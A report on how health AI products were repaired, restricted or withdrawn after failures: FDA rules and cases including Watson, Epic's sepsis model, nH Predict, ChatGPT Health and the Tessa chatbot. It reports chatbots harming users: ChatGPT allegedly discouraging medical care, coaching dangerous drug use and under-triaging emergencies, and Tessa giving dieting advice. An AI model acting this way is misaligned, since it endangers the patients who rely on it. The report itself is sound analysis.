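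Without a deadline, a flawed model can stay in use for years. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), written testimony to a US Senate committee, states that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". It gives no count and covers a family of algorithms from several developers, so it does not establish whether this manufacturer released its repair. Obermeyer also objected that many developers describe cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". An accurate label would warn hospitals against using the model to measure need, though it would not repair the model.

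### A general chatbot with no defined patient group

A general chatbot answers questions from almost anyone, so its developer has not defined which patients it is for. The potential harm therefore varies widely. A wrong answer about vitamins may have no effect, but one about chest pain could delay emergency care. The developer can count complaints but usually doesn't know how many users followed bad advice or what happened to them.

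Doctors may recognise a wrong answer, but members of the public often ask because they don't know the answer. Without the model, one person could see a doctor that afternoon, while another would get no advice.

Developers can test a repaired model by asking doctors to grade its answers to sample questions. Passing this test gives limited assurance about other questions, because a sample cannot represent a group of patients that nobody has defined, and retraining a model to improve its answers on one topic can change its answers on others.

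Restricting the model is usually the best first response. The developer could block requests for infant drug doses, for example, and direct users who describe a possible heart attack to emergency services. It could also offer health advice through a separate product for a defined group, such as adults with diabetes, and test it on that group. But users can reword a blocked request, and broad refusals may hurt people with nowhere else to ask. Withdrawing the whole chatbot would remove many uses unrelated to health, so it makes sense only if the harm is severe and the developer can't isolate it.

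### How US device rules treat updates

In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally need new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from untested updates but can delay repairs. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan.

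The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a three-part plan for AI devices. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It must set the standard for passing those tests beforehand. The FDA generally recommends external validation at several sites. The 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

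Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed method. If an update fails the agreed test, releasing it anyway would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court injunction. This encourages companies to test repairs before patients encounter them. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so it may not help with a newly discovered flaw. It also doesn't require the manufacturer to make the changes it lists.

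Recall rules apply when a device already on the market violates the law. The FDA counts repairs made where the device is in use as recalls, even if nothing is removed. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) describes an infusion pump with a calculation error that gives patients too little fluid. Installing corrected software on the pumps in hospitals is generally a recall.

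Whether a change is a recall or an ordinary improvement depends partly on what the company promised. The FDA gives the example of a blood test that a company says detects 95% of positive samples. If the detection rate falls to 90% and the company restores it, the FDA generally considers this a recall. Raising the rate from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. By the same reasoning, correcting an alert threshold could be a recall if the model had missed more cases than the vendor claimed. It would be harder to hold a vendor to vague claims. However, companies must report corrections they make to reduce a health risk from the device, normally within 10 working days.

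Companies start most recalls voluntarily. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and tell users to stop using it, but the agency rarely does.

### Products outside the device rules

These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device, and some health AI does not. A 2016 law excludes clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations, from that category if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that person review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

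The FDA published new guidance on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026, and reissued the decision support document on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

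Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a clinician a single recommendation still fails the third condition. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define that phrase. Companies may therefore have considerable room to decide that their own products qualify.

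An analysis in the National Law Review reports that the FDA also dropped "time-critical decision making" as a feature that makes software a device. But software that makes certain urgent predictions still counts as a device, including software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

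The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that makes no reference to disease is not a device, while the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease. The table gives examples from the two guidance documents.

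| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Analyses a scan, a heart trace or continuous glucose readings for a medical purpose | Device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Meets all four conditions for decision support | Not a device |
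| Tracks sleep or exercise without referring to disease | Not a device |
| Promotes healthy habits that may help people live well with type 2 diabetes | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Claims to help treat an anxiety disorder | Not covered by the wellness policy |

A score that predicts spending from insurance claims uses no images or signals, so it could also fall outside the device rules if it met the remaining conditions. The regulatory status of general chatbots is less clear. Software for patients does not qualify for the decision support exclusion, but it is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot could fall under the wellness policy if its maker advertises it for managing stress, but not if the maker advertises it for treating anxiety.

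If a product is not a device, these rules do not require the company to report repairs to the FDA or seek approval for updates. The FDA also says that a product is not shown to be safe or effective just because its wellness policy covers it. For many products, then, it is mainly the vendor and its customers who decide whether to repair or withdraw them.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Hospitals can prepare for this decision by setting stopping criteria, the conditions under which they will switch a model off. Estiri (2026) argues in *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine in June, that a hospital unable to state its stopping criteria has deployed AI "without adequately considering patient safety". Estiri also claims that few institutions can specify what level of performance would trigger a reassessment,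 but offers no survey to support this and proposes no thresholds.

Agreeing on the criteria before deployment makes it harder to explain away bad results later. Once the model is in use, escalation of commitment may distort the judgement of the people who chose it, and the vendor has revenue to protect.

A fixed performance limit could remove a tool that still improves on existing care. Suppose a hospital will switch off a stroke detection tool if doctors using it catch fewer than 80% of strokes. The rate falls to 75%, but doctors without the tool would catch only 65%. If false alarms are no worse, switching it off would mean missing 10 more strokes in every 100. The same rule could keep a harmful tool. If doctors caught 82% of strokes with it and 85% without it, perhaps because they relied on it too much, the tool would still meet the 80% limit.

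A model can also fall below a fixed limit by chance. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases on average, and a hospital checks 50 new cases each month and will stop using the model if it catches fewer than half. The model has about a 6% chance of failing in any one month, and about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 12 months. Combining several months of data would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real fault.

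A better criterion would compare the model's results with those of the care patients would otherwise receive, although hospitals may need to switch the model off on some wards to do this. A model that misses a limit could be reviewed promptly instead of permanently removed, but paused immediately if it is linked to a death. Someone other than the vendor and the original buyer should conduct the review, because a flexible rule gives people with a stake in the model more room to excuse it.

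The hospital must also be able to act on the result. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, argue that people can still govern a model whose performance drifts if they monitor it, have authorised procedures for updating it, and can pause it and protect the groups affected. For a hospital, this means naming the person who can switch the model off and keeping staff ready to work without it.

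## Products kept in use after failures were reported

IBM, Epic, UnitedHealth and OpenAI each kept a health AI product in use after doctors, researchers or patients reported serious failures. All four stood to gain from continued use, so their conduct is consistent with a commercial motive. Proving that revenue drove their decisions would require more direct evidence, such as a message in which a manager weighs lost sales against harm to patients, and very little such evidence is public.

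### Watson for Oncology

Doctors entered a cancer patient's details into IBM's Watson for Oncology, and the software sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. IBM spent years training it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, according to *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* (Doyen and Dadario, 2022).

Much of Watson's training used hypothetical patients, according to *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018), an article by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz for the health news site STAT. They had obtained slides that a senior IBM health executive presented in June and July 2017. A few specialists had written the training cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and the software learned which treatments they preferred. Invented cases can cover rare combinations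 of symptoms and reflect current practice, whereas old records include outdated treatments. But invented patients have no outcomes, so the software could not learn from them which treatments had kept people alive.

The slides also described unsafe advice. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the software suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug whose label warned against giving it to patients with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed this example came from a test, not a real patient's care. The article did not identify anyone injured by the software.

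Most outside studies measured how often the software agreed with doctors. In Bengaluru, India, it agreed with a hospital's cancer specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, after the specialists reviewed the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with it only about a third of the time and dropped it. Neither figure measures clinical benefit, because a disagreement does not show who is right, and software that always agrees with specialists adds little where specialists are available.

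Some IBM managers therefore knew of unsafe recommendations by the summer of 2017. IBM kept selling the product, and about 230 hospitals were using it a year later. The company told STAT that it had improved the software in response to customers' feedback and new evidence, with 11 releases over the preceding year, and had added national treatment guidelines for several cancers. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the advice reflected one hospital's preferences, but it leaves open whether the unsafe recommendations had stopped. IBM did not publish a trial showing that patients did better with the software.

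MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, a large customer, began a related project with IBM in 2013 and ended it in 2017 because the software had not met its goals, Doyen and Dadario write. MD Anderson was building its own adviser on IBM's technology, separate from the product trained in New York, so the project's failure does not prove that the New York product was unsafe. University auditors found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on the project. They examined contracts and payments, and expressly gave no opinion on whether the software worked.

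In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The announcement's list of products did not include Watson for Oncology. IBM had spent billions of dollars buying health data companies, and it charged hospitals for each patient whose case they ran through Watson for Oncology, so it had past spending to justify and current income to protect. These facts are consistent with both a commercial motive and escalation of commitment. But the published slides describe defects and complaints, and do not show anyone at IBM deciding to accept a risk to patients for the sake of sales.

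### The Epic sepsis model

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's original sepsis model missed 67% of cases. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, applied the model to 27,697 patients treated between December 2018 and October 2019. They calculated an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.

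The model flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, but staff had already given 660 of them timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis. The model therefore added much less to ordinary care than even its low detection rate suggests.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. A better alert threshold might have helped, but closing the gap in AUROC would have required a different model or different data, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

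Hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt the model. Ross reported for STAT in July 2021 that Epic paid health systems up to $1 million through a programme for adopting its tools, including its prediction algorithms. Such payments resemble the rebates that many suppliers offer, and hospitals could use them to cover the staff time that a new tool requires. But they also reward hospitals for installing a tool whether or not it works, and could lead a hospital to skip its own checks. The payments are the clearest sign in this case of a commercial interest in adoption, but they do not explain why Epic left the original model in use after the Michigan results were published.

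The evidence was also more mixed than the Michigan study alone suggests. At MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of alerts based on Epic's score with 598 emergency patients. When staff saw the alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. They also spent more of the following four weeks alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial took place in one emergency department, where pharmacists as well as doctors received the alerts. But it measured outcomes that matter to patients, and its results make an immediate withdrawal of the original model in 2021 look harder to justify.

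Hospitals could stop the sepsis alerts themselves, and Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses were receiving too many. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily sepsis alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Epic released its revised model in 2022, at most a little over a year after the Michigan study. The company changed the definition of sepsis that the model learned from, made it rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. These changes address the faults that outsiders had described. The revised model ranked patients better than the original at all four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues. No comparable trial has shown that it improves survival or recovery.

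Many organisations were still using the original model four years after the Michigan study. Epic could have set a date to end support for it, as software companies often do, although hospitals that had tuned it carefully might have objected.

### nH Predict

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient would need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The algorithm compared the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of about six million earlier patients. Its estimate included a likely discharge date.

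The forecast mattered because Medicare pays a private Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. If a patient leaves a nursing home a week earlier, the insurer saves the cost of that week. This saving is proper if the patient is ready to go home but harmful otherwise.

In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care, knowing that the algorithm was usually wrong. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appealed denials, and more than 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed. One of the members who died, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family alleges that it paid for about a year of his care after UnitedHealth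 stopped paying.

The reversal figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate, although it is called one in the complaint. If 1,000 patients receive denials and 0.2% appeal, two patients appeal and one or two win. The other 998 denials could be right or wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials may be well below 90%. But many old and ill people do not appeal even when they have a strong case, so the low appeal rate is not evidence that most denials were correct.

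UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because a clinician may sign every denial but be under pressure to follow the tool's forecast.

Ross and Bob Herman reported on that pressure for STAT in 2023. According to former employees and internal documents, managers had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, which the company later tightened to 1%. If the report is accurate, it comes closer to showing a commercial motive than anything published about the other three products, because such a target leaves little room to respond to patients who recover slowly. It does not show that managers knew the forecasts were wrong. A company could set the same target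 because it sincerely believed that extra days do patients no good.

Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. They also found that the refusal rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. UnitedHealth changed several of its procedures during this period, so the figures, which come from its own records, do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealth said that the report misrepresented its practices.

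In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those points. The judge allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal fairly, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The judge did not rule on whether UnitedHealth had replaced doctors' judgement with the algorithm or whether the forecasts were inaccurate.

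### ChatGPT Health: launch and first test

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. Others could join a waiting list, and the company planned to open the product to all users "in the coming weeks". People could connect their medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT so that it could use information such as test results or medicines in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI said more than 260 doctors had helped shape its answers, including how urgently it should advise people to see a clinician.

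The first independent test of ChatGPT Health appeared on 23 February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Doctors wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, and 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

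In half the descriptions, three doctors had agreed on a single right answer. ChatGPT Health chose that answer for 93% of the cases that called for seeing a doctor within weeks, but did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor. In 33 of 64 emergency answers (52%), it advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

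Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 88% of answers and ketoacidosis in 16%, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 answers. The 52% error rate would be a poor estimate for emergencies in general, because it covers only two conditions, both of which worsen over hours.

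A finding about ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner has received less attention but may matter more for this product. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description gave only symptoms, the banner appeared in all 16 variants. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it never appeared. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four.

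ChatGPT Health's selling point is that it can read people's laboratory results. In the test, such findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly because they stopped the chatbot from sending healthy people to the doctor. In emergencies, under-triage was slightly more common with these findings than without them (56% compared with 47%), although the difference could easily be due to chance. Better average performance may hide worse performance for the few patients in most danger.

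### The dispute over the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because people do not usually talk to ChatGPT in the way the study tested.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The Australian team gave the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. The original prompts had forced the chatbot to pick a letter and forbidden it to ask questions. The team kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both. Two of the six models sorted the free-text answers into the four categories, and sometimes disagreed. The table shows how many answers sent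 the patient to the emergency department, the correct advice in every row according to the original study.

| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
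| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Overall, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models could answer freely and 21% when they answered the patient's wording with a letter. More natural conditions thus made the chatbots look less safe, contrary to what OpenAI's objection would suggest. The same team had found the reverse in an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

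The free answers were also less alarming than one would expect from the 50% figure. All of those counted as errors told the patient to see a doctor soon, and many said when to go to hospital at once. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. A doctor who reviewed two answers to the symptoms-only emergencies considered both safe, and did not agree with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

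Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions. They accept that their experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. The figures in the table come from only one of the 16 variants of each description. On those variants, ChatGPT Health had made one emergency error in four answers, which is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

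Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, since real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. That is plausible, but in real use a chatbot can ask about missing symptoms and revise its advice after the reply. Many of the free-form answers in the Australian study did ask the patient something, but neither study let the patient reply. The dispute matters less for the crisis banner, because the researchers only recorded whether it appeared and nobody had to reduce a careful answer to a single letter.

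### What OpenAI changed before the US rollout

The waiting list lasted more than six months after the launch, until OpenAI opened Health to adult users in the United States on 23 July 2026. In the terms used for flawed models, OpenAI had restricted the product while refining it, and then lifted the restriction.

In between, OpenAI replaced the underlying models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, claims that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, was much better than its predecessor at recognising when someone needs urgent care, asking for missing information and explaining uncertainty. The company asked doctors to answer representative health questions in writing, with unlimited time and use of the internet but not AI. A separate panel of doctors compared their answers with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated GPT-5.5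 Instant above both the doctors and the older models. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed fewer warning signs.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations automatically and reports that the share of health answers with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. It does not give the starting share, so the number of answers that still contain errors is unknown. With billions of health messages a week, even a small share would mean many such answers. Even an answer with no factual errors can include advice that would make a patient wait too long.

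OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that doctors tested the product extensively before the rollout, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model for paying users, was OpenAI's strongest yet for health. Neither announcement gives an under-triage rate or results from a new test of the crisis banner. The improvements may well have fixed both problems, since OpenAI lists recognising urgent cases among the skills it worked on. But OpenAI chose the questions, the standards and the figures it published.

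One outside study offers some support. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5 and two rivals on questions about breathing problems, where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers on high-risk cases (8%), compared with 16% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The researchers used different cases from the February study and did not test the Health product with connected records, so the fall from 52% to 8% is not a measured improvement.

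OpenAI also changed the product's design. In January, Health was a separate space, and information from it never reached a user's other chats. But people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. From July, users could let ChatGPT draw on their connected records in any conversation. This is convenient and could make advice safer, for example if the chatbot accounts for an allergy when suggesting a recipe. It also extends the product's influence to conversations that users may not think of as medical.

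The 70% figure weakens the case for a halt. In January, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about their health, and most would have continued if OpenAI had cancelled ChatGPT Health. A halt would have protected only people who would trust the chatbot more, or get worse advice from it, because it could see their records. The finding about laboratory results and the crisis banner is a reason to take the risk to those people seriously.

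### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

The day before the rollout, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT advised him to stay at home and move little after repeated dizzy spells. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the chatbot allegedly said it was probably nothing dangerous. He was hospitalized the next day with a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors thought the lack of movement had probably caused. Winters also claims in the lawsuit that the chatbot stopped suggesting he see a doctor as the conversations went on, and later argued against the rehabilitation his doctors had prescribed.

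Winters is seeking damages and an order that would make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. Winters also asks the court to pause Health until outsiders have audited its safety. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the matter.

These allegations concern GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI retired in February 2026, and conversations from before Health existed. Even if Winters proves all of them, they would be weak evidence about the product that OpenAI released in July. But they describe a danger that single-question tests cannot detect, in which a chatbot becomes less cautious over months of conversation.

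OpenAI had probably settled its rollout plans before Winters sued, so the launch is unlikely to have been a response to the case. But the company had an earlier warning in May, when the parents of a man who died of an overdose sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son to take a dangerous combination of drugs. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that they, too, asked for a halt to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*) that the conversations used a version it no longer offered, and that it had continued to strengthen the chatbot's handling of sensitive situations.

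In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters's lawyers accuse OpenAI of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI does have a commercial interest, since Health gives people a reason to use ChatGPT more often and the company reserves its strongest health model for subscribers. But it also offers Health to free users, says that it does not use connected records to target adverts, and held back the full US launch for months, though a faster launch would have brought in users sooner. The delay could reflect caution, technical difficulties or both.

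### How the four cases compare

Refinement clearly improved one product, Epic's. Outsiders identified specific faults, the company changed the parts responsible, and other outsiders found the new version more accurate at every site they tested. The improvement reached patients slowly because some hospitals kept using the old version.

IBM's updates to Watson for Oncology seem to have delayed a halt to its use. The company responded to reports of unsafe advice with a series of new releases but did not show that any of them benefited patients, and some hospitals stopped using the product before IBM discontinued it. A pause in 2017 would have done little harm to patients at hospitals with experienced cancer specialists, who could choose treatments without the software. It might have done more harm at hospitals without such specialists. Nobody has documented an injury, so the delay may have mainly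 wasted money and time.

UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict caused the denials and has not announced a fix that outsiders could assess. To find out whether the forecasts were wrong, researchers would need to compare them with how patients fared after UnitedHealth stopped paying for their care, including the great majority who never appealed. The lawsuit could reveal some of those records, though UnitedHealth may settle first.

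The missing evidence on ChatGPT Health would be easy to collect, because the February descriptions are public and the original test needed only 960 answers. Repeating the test on the current product, with connected test results and prepared replies to the chatbot's questions, would show whether OpenAI's new models fixed the problems or only raised the company's own scores.

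## Products withdrawn or restricted after problems

Companies have discontinued or corrected health AI products after problems emerged, but nobody keeps a complete count. The broadest evidence comes from recalls of AI devices that the FDA has cleared for sale.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. The total came to 182, because some devices had several recalls and some recalls covered several devices.

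A recall can be a software repair that leaves the device in place. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have been unrelated to the AI.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test it on patients first. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may mean that faulty devices are still in use, or only that paperwork is unfinished.

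Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after the researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Validation could mean a test on old records, which is much weaker evidence than a trial of clinical benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows how rare such trials are.

A newer analysis found a weaker link between validation and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They counted 43 recalled devices and few formal withdrawals. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After the researchers allowed for other differences, a typical device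 had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap widely.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead public companies to launch products sooner, and call for more research on this.

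The study cannot prove that explanation, because the researchers did not measure pressure from investors or determine when each company would have launched without it. Private companies have investors too, and a start-up short of cash may feel more pressure than a large listed manufacturer. Public companies may also have more units in use, so someone is more likely to find a fault. Their legal departments may report small corrections that a start-up would release as ordinary updates, which the study did not count.

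Public companies may also make more of the scanners and monitors that contain AI, which have more parts that can fail. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference or for sales. A better test of investor pressure would compare the same companies before and after they went public.

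Recall figures also leave out products that never went through the FDA, including most health chatbots. The next four cases involve such products.

### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. The company Cass ran it as a free service. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa had advised Maxwell to eat at least 500 fewer calories a day than she burned. A focus on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse.

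NEDA had received a warning in October 2022, about seven months before the shutdown, when the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. That wording soon disappeared. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says the company also corrected an unsuitable answer early in 2023, though NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she does not know which incident he means. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Thompson said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and NEDA "hadn't seen that kind of commentary" before Maxwell's complaint. This may be true of the calorie targets, but NEDA already knew about the snack advice.

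A feature added after testing probably caused the worst of the problem with Tessa. NEDA said that the chatbot had been through a randomised trial with 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. The researchers who built it say that the version they tested could give only prewritten answers. In 2022 Cass added a feature that could generate new ones, so the trial could not show how the altered chatbot would behave. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change, while Thompson says NEDA did not know about it and would have refused.

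The original design may not have been entirely safe either. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes the claim that Tessa was purely scripted. It describes Tessa replying "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends.

Cass provided Tessa free, so NEDA gave up no fees by stopping it. But CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that NEDA had planned to rely on Tessa after closing its helpline, whose staff had voted to unionise. Thompson later described the helpline's closure and the use of Tessa as separate decisions. NEDA said it shut Tessa down for safety reasons, but publicity probably affected the timing. After the first complaint, NEDA and Cass had corrected the wording and kept Tessa running. By the time of the shutdown, Maxwell had posted about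 the chatbot on social media and the helpline's closure was already in the news.

### Yara AI

Yara AI was a start-up that offered a free chatbot for emotional support. Its founders, the technology executive Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott, closed it in November 2025 and cancelled a planned subscription service. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes a LinkedIn post in which Braidwood wrote that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis turns to it.

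*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Braidwood said nothing alarming had happened on Yara itself. The warnings came from elsewhere, including the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, whose parents blame the chatbot, and reports of psychosis linked to chatbots. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI for therapy. Braidwood decided to shut Yara down that autumn, when OpenAI said more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

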